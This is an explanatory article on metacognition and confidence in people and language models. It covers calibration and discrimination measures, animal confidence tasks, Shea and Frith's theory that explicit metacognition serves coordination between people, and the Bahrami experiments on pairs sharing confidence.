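# Implicit and explicit metacognition, and what confidence reports are for, in people and in language models

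## What are metacognition and confidence, and how are they measured?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, such as remembering, perceiving and deciding. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the idea in the 1970s, and textbooks often shorten it to "thinking about thinking". Much of the experimental work on it concerns confidence, a person's estimate of the probability that their answer or decision is correct. People act on their confidence and also report it to others. Researchers have recently begun to study confidence in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose answers can also include phrases such as "I'm 70% sure".

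### Monitoring, control and confidence

A shopper on her way to the supermarket wonders whether she turned off the stove. She remembers her hand on the knob, but the memory might be from yesterday. Judging how far to trust that memory is monitoring, and going back to check or deciding to walk on is control. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she turned the stove off, 70% is her confidence. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens drew this arrangement as a loop in 1990. In the loop, as *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition* by Friedemann, Bang and Yeung describes it, remembering or perceiving happens at a lower level, and a higher level receives information about it and sends control back down.

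Confidence in this sense is always about one's own judgement or action. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses "certainty" for degrees of belief about everything else, such as whether it will rain. Confidence differs because it draws on a model of oneself, even though the probability that a shopper is right that her stove is off is the same as the probability that it is off. A shopper who thinks she is absent-minded will trust the same faint memory of turning it off less than one who doesn't, and either may be wrong about how absent-minded she is. Fleming uses this to explain why people's confidence sometimes diverges from their actual performance.

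What someone does depends on the stakes as well as her confidence. A shopper who is 95% sure she turned off the stove may still go back to check, because a fire would be far worse than a twenty-minute walk. This matters for deciding which kinds of control count as metacognition. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) reserve the term for control that uses a metacognitive representation, meaning a representation of a property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability. On their definition, a shopper who turns back because her memory is faint is engaged in metacognition, but one who turns back every time simply because she dreads fires is not, since she acts only on the value of avoiding a fire.

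The definition of metacognition doesn't require awareness. Shea and colleagues give the example of a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the group carries information about how reliable that estimate is, and if the brain weights the estimate according to this spread, that counts as metacognition. This automatic kind of metacognition is implicit. Explicit metacognition is conscious and can be reported verbally, and Shea and colleagues argue that it mainly serves to help people coordinate with one another.

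### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers a person gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if right answers receive more confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists often call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe an imaginary quiz player whose confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones but is badly calibrated. She gets 60% of the questions right, rates every right answer 90% likely to be correct, and rates every wrong answer 80%. Her average confidence is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. Calibration can also be measured separately at each confidence level. All the answers she rated at 90% were right, a gap of 10 points, and all those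 she rated at 80% were wrong, a gap of 80 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 points. Computer scientists call this figure the expected calibration error, and it would be zero for a perfectly calibrated person.

Yet anyone who knew Anna's habits could mark her quiz from her ratings alone. The AUROC measures this. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Anna's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and her ratings put all 24 in the correct order, so her AUROC is 1, the best possible. If Ben takes the same quiz, also gets six right, and says "60%" every time, his calibration is perfect. But all 24 of his pairs are ties, so his AUROC is 0.5, the value for chance. Someone with time to check only four answers before handing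 in the quiz could use Anna's ratings to find the four wrong ones, but Ben's ratings would not help.

Real people fall in between. If Anna had given 95% to one of her wrong answers, that answer would outrank all six right ones, leaving 18 of the 24 pairs in order and an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. At a threshold of 92%, none of Anna's right answers and one of her four wrong ones would be above it. At 85%, all the right answers would be above it, but still only that one wrong answer. The area under the curve is again 0.75. The calculation works for any signal and any two kinds of case, so a researcher can also use it to measure how well a signal separates the questions a model answers from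 those it declines.

Some popular scores mix calibration with discrimination. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *c*)², where *f* is the confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Anna, with her original ratings, scores 0.262 and Ben scores 0.24. Ben does slightly better, although his ratings don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. Fleming and Lau show how to split the score into a part for calibration, a part for discrimination, and a part that depends only on how often the person is right. Anna's poor calibration adds 0.262 to her score and her discrimination subtracts 0.24, while both parts are zero for Ben.

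AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, so a higher AUROC may mean only that the task was easier. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random between two options. Half her answers are right by luck, and introspection can't separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Psychologists try to correct for skill with meta-*d*′, which uses a person's confidence ratings to estimate how well she would have to perform the task to produce them if she judged her own answers ideally. Dividing meta-*d*′ by her actual performance gives her metacognitive efficiency. An efficiency of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost by the time she rates her confidence.

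No measure is free of these problems. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large human datasets. All 17 were valid in the sense that their values fell when he corrupted a few of the confidence ratings. But many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave rather different values when the same people were tested in another session. The dependence on task performance also complicates comparisons between people and language models. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that one study that found similar AUROCs in the two had not matched them for accuracy.

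### Ratings, wagers, opting out and waiting

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask for it. After each answer, participants give a percentage or pick a point on a scale. They can also give the rating before the answer, as when students judge how likely they are to recall a word pair tomorrow, or whether they would recognise an answer they can't recall now. In a variant that Fleming describes, people compare two of their past decisions and choose the one they trust more. This avoids the problem that people use scales differently, so one person's "4" may be another person's "3".

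Confidence can also be measured with wagers instead of a rating scale. A person who has just made a decision bets money on it, and the experimenter assumes that greater confidence leads to bigger bets. A similar method works without words. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes an experiment with nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. The experimenter hid a grape under one of two cups, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen, and the ape chose a cup. The experimenter then replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the ape choose again. An ape that saw where the grape went should keep its cup. If the ape guessed, its cup holds half a grape on average, so even a slight dislike of risk should lead it to switch.

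In an opt-out task, the subject can avoid the decision. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* analyses a task in which monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported whether the dots were drifting left or right by moving their eyes to one of two targets. A correct report earned a large drop of juice and a wrong one earned nothing. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared that gave a smaller but guaranteed drop. A monkey that chooses the guaranteed drop more often when the motion is hard to see is behaving as an unsure person would.

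Animals can also stake time on a choice. In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, rats judged whether a noisy striped pattern was horizontal or vertical and poked the matching side of a touchscreen. A reward might then arrive after a delay, and the rat could either wait for it or give up and start a new trial. The experimenters took longer waits as a sign of greater confidence. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* used a similar task in which monkeys received water only if they chose the correct picture and kept a hand pressed on it for a required time, which varied between about 5 and 11 seconds.

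All of these behavioural measures mix confidence with something else, such as appetite for risk, thirst or impatience. An animal may also have merely learned to avoid a certain kind of stimulus because it brings little reward, without representing its own uncertainty. Shea and colleagues answer this objection with recordings from single neurons in monkeys and rats, where the animals' choices followed signals in the brain more closely than they followed the stimulus. Waiting times also can't be used to measure calibration, because they aren't probabilities. A seven-second wait can only be longer or shorter than the wait after another decision, so waiting times yield an AUROC but no calibration error.

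### Confidence in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

These probabilities supply the first measure of confidence. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the token "B" a probability of 0.80, the experimenter takes 0.80 as its confidence in B. This measure is called log-probability confidence because software usually reports the logarithms of the probabilities. The raw numbers are often badly calibrated, so experimenters usually rescale them. A common method is to divide the logarithms by a constant, chosen on a separate set of questions so that,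 for example, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Open questions need a different measure of confidence, because the probability of a right answer is spread over all the ways of phrasing it. Steyvers and Peters describe a method from Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in which the model writes an answer, a follow-up prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the experimenter records the probability the model assigns to the token "true". Other researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

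Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either in words ("I'm not certain") or as a percentage. The model generates this statement token by token, like the rest of its reply. It can give "B" a probability of 0.80 and then write "95%", since nothing in the procedure makes the two match. Several studies have found that log-probability confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

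Steyvers and Peters call measures based on token probabilities "implicit" and stated confidence "explicit". The first label is easily confused with implicit metacognition in people, a process in which the brain uses a signal about its own reliability. Log-probability confidence is a number that an outside observer can calculate whether or not the model uses it. The same caution applies to the rat, although there the experimenter at least starts from something the animal did.

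### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model turns incoming text into final probabilities through many layers of computation. The numbers that a layer passes on are its activations. Researchers rely mostly on two tools to study what happens in these layers.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples, such as replies they have marked right or wrong, and then test the probe on new examples. If it separates right replies from wrong ones with a high AUROC, the activations contain information about correctness, though the model may not use it.

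Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is running. The researcher picks a direction, often the average difference between the activations for two kinds of example, adds some multiple of it to the activations, and observes whether the model's behaviour changes, for instance whether it declines more questions. A change in behaviour is evidence that the direction can influence it, but a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so careful experimenters also try random directions of the same size.

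## What did Shea, Frith and colleagues propose?

Implicit metacognition works without awareness. The brain can give a blurry image less weight than a sharp one without the person noticing, and people often slow down after mistakes they don't know they have made. Many other animals also seem to monitor and control their own processing in this way. Shea and colleagues asked why, if implicit metacognition is so widespread and works so well, people also represent their own processes explicitly, so that they can think and say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful".

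Shea, Frith and colleagues proposed that implicit metacognition serves to control processes within one agent (intra-personal control), while explicit metacognition serves to control processes spread over two or more agents who share a task (supra-personal control). For example, if two hikers disagree about which path leads to the hut, and one says "I'm fairly sure, I came this way last year", both know whose memory to follow.

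In their 2014 article, Shea and colleagues call the two kinds system 1 and system 2 metacognition, after a well-known theory in psychology. In that theory, system 2 relies on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. It is therefore slow, takes problems one at a time, and does worse when the person has something else to keep in mind. System 1 covers the many fast processes that run side by side without working memory. Some psychologists doubt that the mind divides so neatly, but Shea and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on the details. In their glossary, a representation is conscious if a person can use it, without further processing, to speak, to reason or to store a memory. This definition leaves open how it feels to have one.

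### Frith's earlier argument

The idea grew out of a paper that Chris Frith, one of the 2014 authors, wrote alone. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) argued that the "major, if not the only, function" of explicit metacognition is to improve people's dealings with one another. Part of his reason was that it is rather bad at informing people about their own minds, which looks like its obvious function. In one experiment he describes, shoppers chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained it. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the jam they had rejected. More than half of the time the shoppers didn't notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In another experiment, people lifted a finger whenever they felt the urge and reported when the urge came. The brain activity associated with the movement began about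 300 milliseconds before the reported urge.

Frith concludes that people don't need to reflect on an action to produce it. Reflection may matter more afterwards, when they experience an outcome as intended or accidental and hold each other responsible. He cites a game in which players put money into a shared pool and could pay to punish those who gave too little. They punished unfair players who had chosen freely, but not those who had only followed written instructions, though the money lost was the same.

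People can also cooperate without any explicit metacognition. In another example from Frith, a participant pressed a left-hand button when a red signal appeared and ignored green ones. She was equally fast whether the red signal appeared on the left or the right. When a second person sat beside her and pressed a right-hand button for green, she became slower at red signals on the right, as if she were doing both jobs herself. She kept track of her partner's task automatically, even though it slowed her down. Frith calls this automatic regard for what others know and intend the "we-mode", and he thinks it explains much of how people act together.

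Explicit metacognition must then add something to the we-mode, and Frith proposes that it lets people discuss their perceptions and decisions and so improve them. He compares people with honeybees, which share information about nest sites by dancing and choose better as a swarm than a single bee would. But bees can do this only for a few fixed problems, whereas people who meet an unfamiliar task together quickly find words for how sure they are. He even suggests that poor introspection helps. People have no direct view of their own mental processes, so their beliefs about these processes are open to correction by others. Frith speculates that explicit metacognition starts out as a blank slate and is shaped by social life.

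Poor introspection is weak evidence for a social function, however, since people may be bad at something that evolved for their private benefit. The jam experiment also concerns people's reasons for their preferences, and a shopper who can't explain why she prefers the apricot jam may still judge accurately whether she has tasted it before. The 2014 article concentrates on confidence, which is easier to check against the facts.

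### When does a signal become a metacognitive representation?

The 2014 argument depends on a distinction between metacognitive information and metacognitive representation. In the earlier example, the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. Two such groups might both average 40 spikes per second, with individual neurons firing at between 38 and 42 in one group and between 20 and 60 in the other. The second group's estimate is less reliable, and a scientist who recorded from both groups could tell this from the spread.

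But information in this sense is just correlation, and Shea and colleagues point out that a brain may carry it without using it. The spread becomes the basis of a metacognitive representation only if disagreement among the neurons behind the second estimate makes the brain rely on that estimate less.

A small calculation shows how much such control can help. Suppose Anna is holding a rod and estimates its length at 10 cm by sight, with a typical error of 1 cm, and at 12 cm by touch, with a typical error of 2 cm. If the two errors are independent, the best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. The weights are 1 and ¼, or 80% and 20%, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm. The typical error of this combined estimate is 1/√(1 + ¼), or about 0.89 cm, which is smaller than that of either sense alone. If Anna's brain ignored reliability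 and took the plain average, the typical error would be √(1² + 2²)/2, or about 1.12 cm, which is worse than using sight alone.

### Why broadcast confidence?

With experience, a person can learn to give more weight to reliable processes without any explicit metacognition. This learning can use the spread of firing rates, the time a process took, or the fact that two incompatible responses are both active, as it would any other useful cue.

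Now suppose that Anna only sees the rod, and Ben only feels it. Her estimate is still 10 cm with a typical error of 1 cm, and his is 12 cm with a typical error of 2 cm. Anna's brain can use the spread in her own visual neurons, but it has no access to the corresponding signals in Ben's brain, and his has no access to hers. If they exchange only their estimates, they have no reason to favour either, and the average has a typical error of 1.12 cm, which is worse than Anna's alone. If she adds "I got a good look" and he adds "I'm really not sure", they can give her estimate more weight and approach the 0.89 cm that one brain would reach by combining both senses well.

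Shea and colleagues' central claim is that the distinctive role of explicit metacognition is to select the signals about reliability that are relevant to other people and broadcast them in a form people can share. Two people need to share some of these signals to coordinate as effectively as one person does, but most of the signals in a brain are no use to anyone else. They don't claim that all joint action depends on explicit metacognition. Two people can move in time with each other just by watching where the other's limbs are going.

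Remembering past results could do some of what confidence reports do. If Anna and Ben measured a hundred rods and checked each one with a ruler, they would learn that Anna is usually more accurate, without either of them saying how sure they were. Confidence reports are more useful when reliability changes from case to case. If the light fails while Anna is measuring the next rod, her record is misleading, and only she knows that she could barely see.

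A harder objection is that people can exchange signals of confidence unconsciously. People who are sure answer quickly and move briskly, and Frith thinks such cues may sometimes let people read others' confidence more accurately than their own. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, a later paper by four of the 2014 authors and Stephen Fleming, add that people automatically express confidence in their posture, gestures and voice, and that others interpret these signals automatically too. If Ben hears how promptly Anna answers and defers to her without thinking, the two have achieved supra-personal control by implicit means. Shea, Frith and colleagues' argument shows that people must exchange signals about reliability, but not that only explicit metacognition can send them. The case for explicit metacognition therefore has to rest on what it can do beyond sending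 a signal.

### Reporting, interpreting and inferring

Shea and colleagues give explicit metacognition three functions. The most obvious is making a representation available for speech, so that Ben can say he isn't sure. It also lets people work out what the representation means for action. When Ben says he isn't sure, the pair might give his estimate less weight, ask him to feel the rod again, or start over with a ruler. The feeling itself doesn't determine which of these is best, and the answer may differ between a game and a building site. This interpretation is harder to explain by automatic cues, at least in a situation the pair has never met.

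The remaining kind of work is inference. Some signals about reliability are already available and only have to be selected, which the authors call direct access. If Anna judges which of two lines is longer, her brain gathers evidence for each answer, and the difference between the two can serve as her confidence. But if a student wonders whether she will still know a word pair tomorrow, the recall hasn't happened yet, so she has to infer her confidence from weak cues, such as how easily the pair comes to mind or how familiar it seems. Response time is another cue. A person who has learned that conflicting evidence slows her down may take a slow answer as a sign that she is unsure, and she can apply the same rule to other people.

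The authors suppose that people use direct access where they can, as in perceptual decisions, and infer their confidence otherwise. Where access is direct, confidence reports should match performance fairly closely, but inference leaves more room for error. Heyes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people studied a list of faces and later said whether each face in a new set had been on it. Some of the test photographs were brightly lit and others were dim. People were less accurate with the bright ones but more confident, presumably because a bright face is easier to process and they took that ease as a sign that they were right.

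Working memory also limits how much a person can broadcast. Shea and colleagues cite some evidence that people under mental load stop relying on several separate cues and use a single summary. Confidence may be such a summary. Suppose Anna and Ben are both looking for a faint difference between two patches. Anna's internal signal averages 2 units with a spread of 1, and Ben's averages 3 units with a spread of 3. Dividing the average by the spread gives 2 for Anna and 1 for Ben, so Anna should be more confident, although Ben's signal is stronger. Shea and colleagues think people who make perceptual decisions together communicate this kind of number, called a *z*-score. They say it is unclear whether the partners could have reported the average and the spread separately, and they leave open whether explicit metacognition has a special format that gives people a common scale.

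### Control now and control later

So far Anna and Ben have used confidence on the task in front of them. Shea and colleagues call this synchronic control, and they distinguish it from diachronic control, in which people talk about their own thought processes to change how someone will think later. A child who has to name as many animals as possible in a minute will soon get stuck. A teacher can tell her to think of farm animals, then pets, and so on, when nothing more comes to mind. The child can then use this strategy whenever she feels she has run out, even when the teacher is gone.

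Such teaching doesn't require an accurate theory of the mind. People are badly wrong about the visual information they use to catch a ball, but a fielder can still usefully call out that she can catch it. Shea, Frith and colleagues say that people's accounts of their own thinking may be sketchy and inaccurate, but that discussion can improve them, and the improved accounts can then change how automatic processes run. If each generation passes on slightly better advice about when to trust a memory or check a result, the improvements can accumulate. They see this as a mechanism for cumulative culture, the gradual improvement of skills and knowledge over generations, which is widely thought to set humans apart.

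In an outside review, *Cumulative culture and explicit metacognition*, Dunstone and Caldwell (2018) distinguish several ways explicit metacognition might help culture accumulate. It could improve what people send to others or how they use what they receive, in each case through knowledge of their own minds or of other people's. They place the 2014 proposal among the ways of improving what people send through knowledge of their own minds. The proposal therefore gives little account of how metacognition helps the receiver. For example, a pupil who knows what she doesn't understand can ask a better question, even if her teacher is bad at reporting confidence.

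### Is this just mind-reading?

Several psychologists had already proposed that metacognition has a social purpose, which is to support mentalising (also called mind-reading), the perceiving or inferring of other people's mental states. Shea and colleagues contrast this view with their own in a deliberate caricature about hunting a rabbit. On the mentalising view, metacognition exists so that one hunter can infer that another has seen the rabbit. On their own view, explicit metacognition exists so that the hunter who has seen it can let the other know that he has a reliable fix on it. His metacognitive representations are primarily about his own processes, and communicating them is essential.

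The contrast is sharper than in Frith's paper, which treats mentalising as metacognition applied to other people. Frith points out that children begin to explain their own actions by what they knew ("I looked in the cupboard because I didn't know...") at about the same age as they begin to explain other people's actions this way, roughly between four and six. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that knowing one's own mind may depend on the ability to read other minds. If he is right, a hunter needs mentalising even to report how good his estimate of the rabbit's position is, and the two views are harder to separate. Dunstone and Caldwell consider it unsettled which ability comes first.

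The listener may need less. Ben could learn that Anna's answers tend to be right when she says "I'm sure", and rely on them accordingly, without thinking about her mind, just as he would read a pressure gauge. But he would need to think about her mind to notice that she says "I'm sure" to impress people, or that she is too modest to say it.

### How strong is the claim?

The claim that explicit metacognition is "for" supra-personal control can mean several things. In its modest form, it means that explicit metacognition plays a role when people successfully coordinate their actions. Few would dispute this, since people plainly talk about how sure they are. Shea and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that the ability to represent one's own processes explicitly evolved because it allowed people to cooperate in more sophisticated ways. On this version, our ancestors may already have had system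 2, and perhaps language, when they acquired the ability to turn signals about reliability from implicit processing into something they could report.

The most radical version is that system 2 evolved to select, construct and broadcast such signals. Slow, conscious, step-by-step thinking would then exist because people needed to tell each other how reliable their perceptions and memories were. Shea, Frith and colleagues raise this possibility without defending it, and they decline to speculate about how any of these steps relates to the origin of consciousness.

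They also leave open whether the selection was genetic or cultural. If it was genetic, explicit metacognition should vary little between cultures and emerge early in children without instruction. By 2020, Heyes and colleagues favored cultural selection. They argue that people learn from others to distinguish feelings of uncertainty from feelings such as fear, and to interpret and communicate them, but accept that genes play some role.

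Shea and colleagues hold that explicit metacognition evolved for dealing with others, for example by telling them "I'm not sure." They acknowledge that its most obvious everyday use is on oneself, as when a student feels unsure of a chapter and decides to reread it, but they hold that this use came later, as a side effect. They reason that automatic learning can already use signals about reliability within one person's head, so representing those signals a second time would have helped a solitary individual little, but would have greatly helped someone who had to coordinate with another person.

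The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that automatic learning is good enough for someone on her own, which Dunstone and Caldwell doubt. They imagine a forager who sees someone else dig up edible tubers. To benefit, she must immediately drop habits that have always served her well, and automatic learning is bad at such sudden changes. But she would face the same problem if she were alone and an accident had churned up the ground and exposed the tubers. Knowing that she doesn't know something would also help her decide to explore, or to keep practising a difficult skill. If explicit metacognition brought such benefits from the start, there is less reason to think that communication came first.

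Even if it did come first, that wouldn't settle what explicit metacognition does now. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal flew with them, but that doesn't make them less useful for flying. Heyes and colleagues say explicit metacognition has both intra-personal and suprapersonal functions. Their examples of intra-personal functions include detecting one's own errors and deciding how long to study.

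### Predictions and evidence

Shea and colleagues make four predictions. The most direct is that when people have to act together on an unfamiliar task, preventing them from talking about their confidence should harm their performance in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself does not. The task has to be new because partners with a well-practised routine may no longer need to talk. A fair test would let each partner see the other's answer in both conditions and vary only whether they can say how sure they are. If Anna and Ben couldn't exchange their estimates of the rod's length, they could hardly combine them, and knowing that Ben was very sure would be useless.

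The second prediction is that mental load, such as having to remember a string of digits, should make people worse at the joint task by making the confidence they communicate less accurate or less fine-grained. Load should do little harm to automatic processes that use signals about reliability within one person's brain. Because Shea, Frith and colleagues define explicit metacognition partly by its reliance on working memory, some effect of load on confidence reports almost follows from the definition. The informative test is whether the damage to the reports accounts for the damage to joint performance.

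They also predict that people who score higher on general intelligence tests will do better at these joint tasks. The prediction follows from the link between intelligence and system 2, but it is a weak test of the theory because people with high scores tend to do better at most mental tasks.

The final prediction is about animals. Suppose a monkey has learned to bet heavily when it is sure of its decision and lightly when it isn't. The internal signal for high confidence might simply trigger the large bet. The experimenter then reverses the rule, so that large bets pay off only after decisions that are probably wrong. Shea, Frith and colleagues say that an animal with explicit metacognition should be able to learn the new rule, since it could represent its confidence and work out what it now means for the bet. They expect that non-human animals cannot. However, trial and error might eventually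 reverse an automatic habit too, so adapting after thousands of attempts would be weak evidence of explicit metacognition. If a monkey adapted almost at once, that would be a serious problem for the view that only humans have explicit metacognition.

Shea, Frith and colleagues describe the evidence for their hypothesis as "limited", and claim preliminary support for only two parts of it. The first is that sharing confidence can benefit a group, for which they cite an experiment on pairs of people who made perceptual decisions together. The second is that instructions and beliefs easily influence explicit metacognition. For this they cite two studies that are not about confidence. One is about when children in Samoa come to understand mental states. In the other, weakening people's belief in free will changed the brain activity that prepares their movements.

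Neither part, if true, bears directly on evolution, because an ability may be useful to groups and easy to influence without having evolved for communication. Evidence from development could be more direct, since a primarily social ability might appear first in social settings. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, hid one of three toy animals and asked three-year-olds who were familiar with all three whether they knew which one was hidden. The children admitted that they didn't know in 63% of cases when a partner who needed their help asked, and in 45% when the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked. The difference is in the direction the social account suggests, but it was not statistically significant.

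## Does sharing confidence help people decide together?

Shea and colleagues base part of their case on an experiment in which two people judged the same faint image and talked over their disagreements. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen, Frith and colleagues, 2010) reports four versions of it, comparing each pair's joint answers with those its better member gave alone. Pairs did better than either partner alone when the two were about equally good at the task and could talk, but not when one was much worse than the other or when they couldn't talk.

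### The experiment

On each trial, both participants saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Every display showed six striped patches in a circle. In one display, one patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest, and the participants had to choose that display. They first answered separately. If they disagreed, they discussed the trial until they settled on a joint answer. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, a later discussion of the experiment, they sat at right angles to each other in a dark room, each with their own screen, and could talk for as long as they liked.

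The odd patch stood out clearly on some trials and hardly at all on others. For each person, the experimenters plotted how often she chose the second display against how much stronger the contrast was there. The slope of the resulting S-shaped curve is her sensitivity. A steep slope means that a small difference in contrast is enough to move her from mostly answering "first" to mostly answering "second". The experimenters plotted each pair's joint answers in the same way, so they could compare the pair's sensitivity with that of each member.

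In the first version, 15 pairs saw identical displays and learned the correct answer after each trial. In every pair, the weaker member was more than half as sensitive as the stronger. The pairs were reliably more sensitive than their better members. Partners can't simply have learned from the feedback who was better and then always deferred to that person, because such a pair could only equal its better member. The weaker members must sometimes have corrected the stronger ones, which requires a pair to know whom to believe on which trial.

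### Following the surer partner

Bahrami and colleagues propose that the partners told each other how confident they were and followed whoever was more confident. Under that assumption, a short calculation gives the size of the gain from deciding together.

Let *d* be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch is in the second display. Anna's brain registers a value *x*₁, which is *d* plus random noise with a typical size of σ₁. Ben's registers *x*₂, which is *d* plus independent noise with a typical size of σ₂. Each of them answers "second" if the registered value is positive. Their sensitivities are *s*₁ = 1/σ₁ and *s*₂ = 1/σ₂, since less noise means a steeper curve. (The slope that the experimenters measured is this number times a constant, so the results below hold for it as well.)

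Each person's confidence depends on the value they registered divided by their own noise, *x*₁/σ₁ for Anna and *x*₂/σ₂ for Ben. This is the *z*-score Shea and colleagues have in mind. Its sign gives the person's answer and its size gives their confidence. If Anna is at +2 and Ben is at −1, they follow Anna. Adding the two numbers and going by the sign of the sum gives the same result.

On average, the sum is *d*/σ₁ + *d*/σ₂, or *d*(*s*₁ + *s*₂). Dividing by σ gives each person's noise a typical size of 1, and two independent noises of size 1 add up to a noise of √2, not 2, because they partly cancel. So the pair behaves like a single observer with sensitivity

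*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

If Anna's sensitivity is 3 and Ben's is 2, the pair's sensitivity is 5/√2, or about 3.54, which is better than Anna's alone. If Ben's is only 1, the pair's is 4/√2, or about 2.83, and Anna would do better without him. When the contrast differs by 0.3 units, Anna alone is right on 82% of trials. The pair is right on 86% if Ben's sensitivity is 2, and on 80% if it is 1. If *s*₁ is Anna's sensitivity and *s*₂ is Ben's, the pair beats Anna only when *s*₁ + *s*₂ is greater than √2 × *s*₁, so Ben needs more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of her sensitivity.

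Bahrami and colleagues compared this model with three others. In the first, the partners share only their answers and toss a coin when they disagree, so the pair's sensitivity is the average of theirs. In the second, they learn from feedback who is better and always follow that person. In the third, each partner shares both the registered value and its noise. The pair can then weight the two values as one brain can weight sight and touch, and reach a sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), the highest possible for any pair.

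| Sensitivities of Anna and Ben | Coin toss | Follow the better one | Follow the surer one | Share value and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 3 and 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.54 | 3.61 |
| 3 and 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Sharing only confidence loses nothing when the partners are equally good at the task, and loses more the further apart their abilities are. Suppose Anna's noise is 1 and Ben's is 3. She registers +1, which favors the second display, and he registers −6, which favors the first. Confidence is the size of the value divided by the noise, so hers is 1 and his is 2, and they follow him. Ben's report is honest, because his own evidence does point strongly to the first display. But if the true difference were anywhere near −6, Anna could hardly have registered +1, so most of what Ben saw must have been noise. Weighting each value by one over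 the square of its noise gives 1 − 6/9 = +0.33, which weakly favors Anna's answer. Anna can't tell from Ben's confidence alone whether he had a faint signal and good eyes or a strong signal and bad eyes.

### One impaired partner, and no talk

The first version of the experiment couldn't show whether partners share their confidence or share value and noise, because the two models predict nearly the same result for partners of similar ability. In the second version, with 11 pairs, the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both, or to neither, in random order. Pairs again beat their better members when both or neither had the extra noise. When only one did, there was no reliable gain, and most pairs whose weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than the stronger one alone. The model in which partners share value and noise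 wrongly predicted a gain in every case.

The confidence model also passed a more exact test. It predicts that the pair's gain, meaning the pair's sensitivity divided by the stronger member's, should equal 0.71 plus 0.71 times the ratio of the weaker member's sensitivity to the stronger's. Bahrami and colleagues fitted a line to their data and got 0.74 plus 0.60 times the ratio, with both numbers within about one standard error of the prediction. But the samples are small, and the line accounts for about half of the variation.

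In the third version, the 14 pairs could not talk. When partners disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to choose between their two answers, and both then learned which answer was right. These pairs did no better than their better members, although each partner saw the other's answers and could learn how often the other was right. In the fourth version, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers. They still did better than their better members, so pairs did not need feedback to benefit from talking.

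That is close to the comparison needed to test Shea and colleagues' most direct prediction, with partners always exchanging answers and only the exchange of confidence varying. But the third version blocked all talk, including about what the partners had seen, and it gave the final decision to one person. The experimenters also didn't record how confident anyone was. They inferred from the pairs' performance that the partners had shared confidence. They acknowledge that the partners might have shared both value and noise and then combined them badly, though they never heard any pair discuss the two separately.

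Other experiments make confidence a more plausible cause. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the gain without any interaction, by taking the more confident person's answer from each pair. *Does interaction matter?* compared this rule with real discussion on a perceptual task. The rule was as accurate as discussion when partners were nearly equally reliable, but less accurate otherwise. Partners who talk consider how credible each other's confidence is, rather than only comparing ratings.

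Partners can also share confidence without words. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, pairs did a similar task by moving a cursor left or right with a device that let each partner feel how hard the other was pushing. After a disagreement, they controlled one cursor together, which followed the average of their movements. The experimenters conclude that pairs can share confidence through force alone. This is supra-personal control without speech, but it needn't be implicit in Shea and colleagues' sense, since a person may push hard because she is consciously sure.

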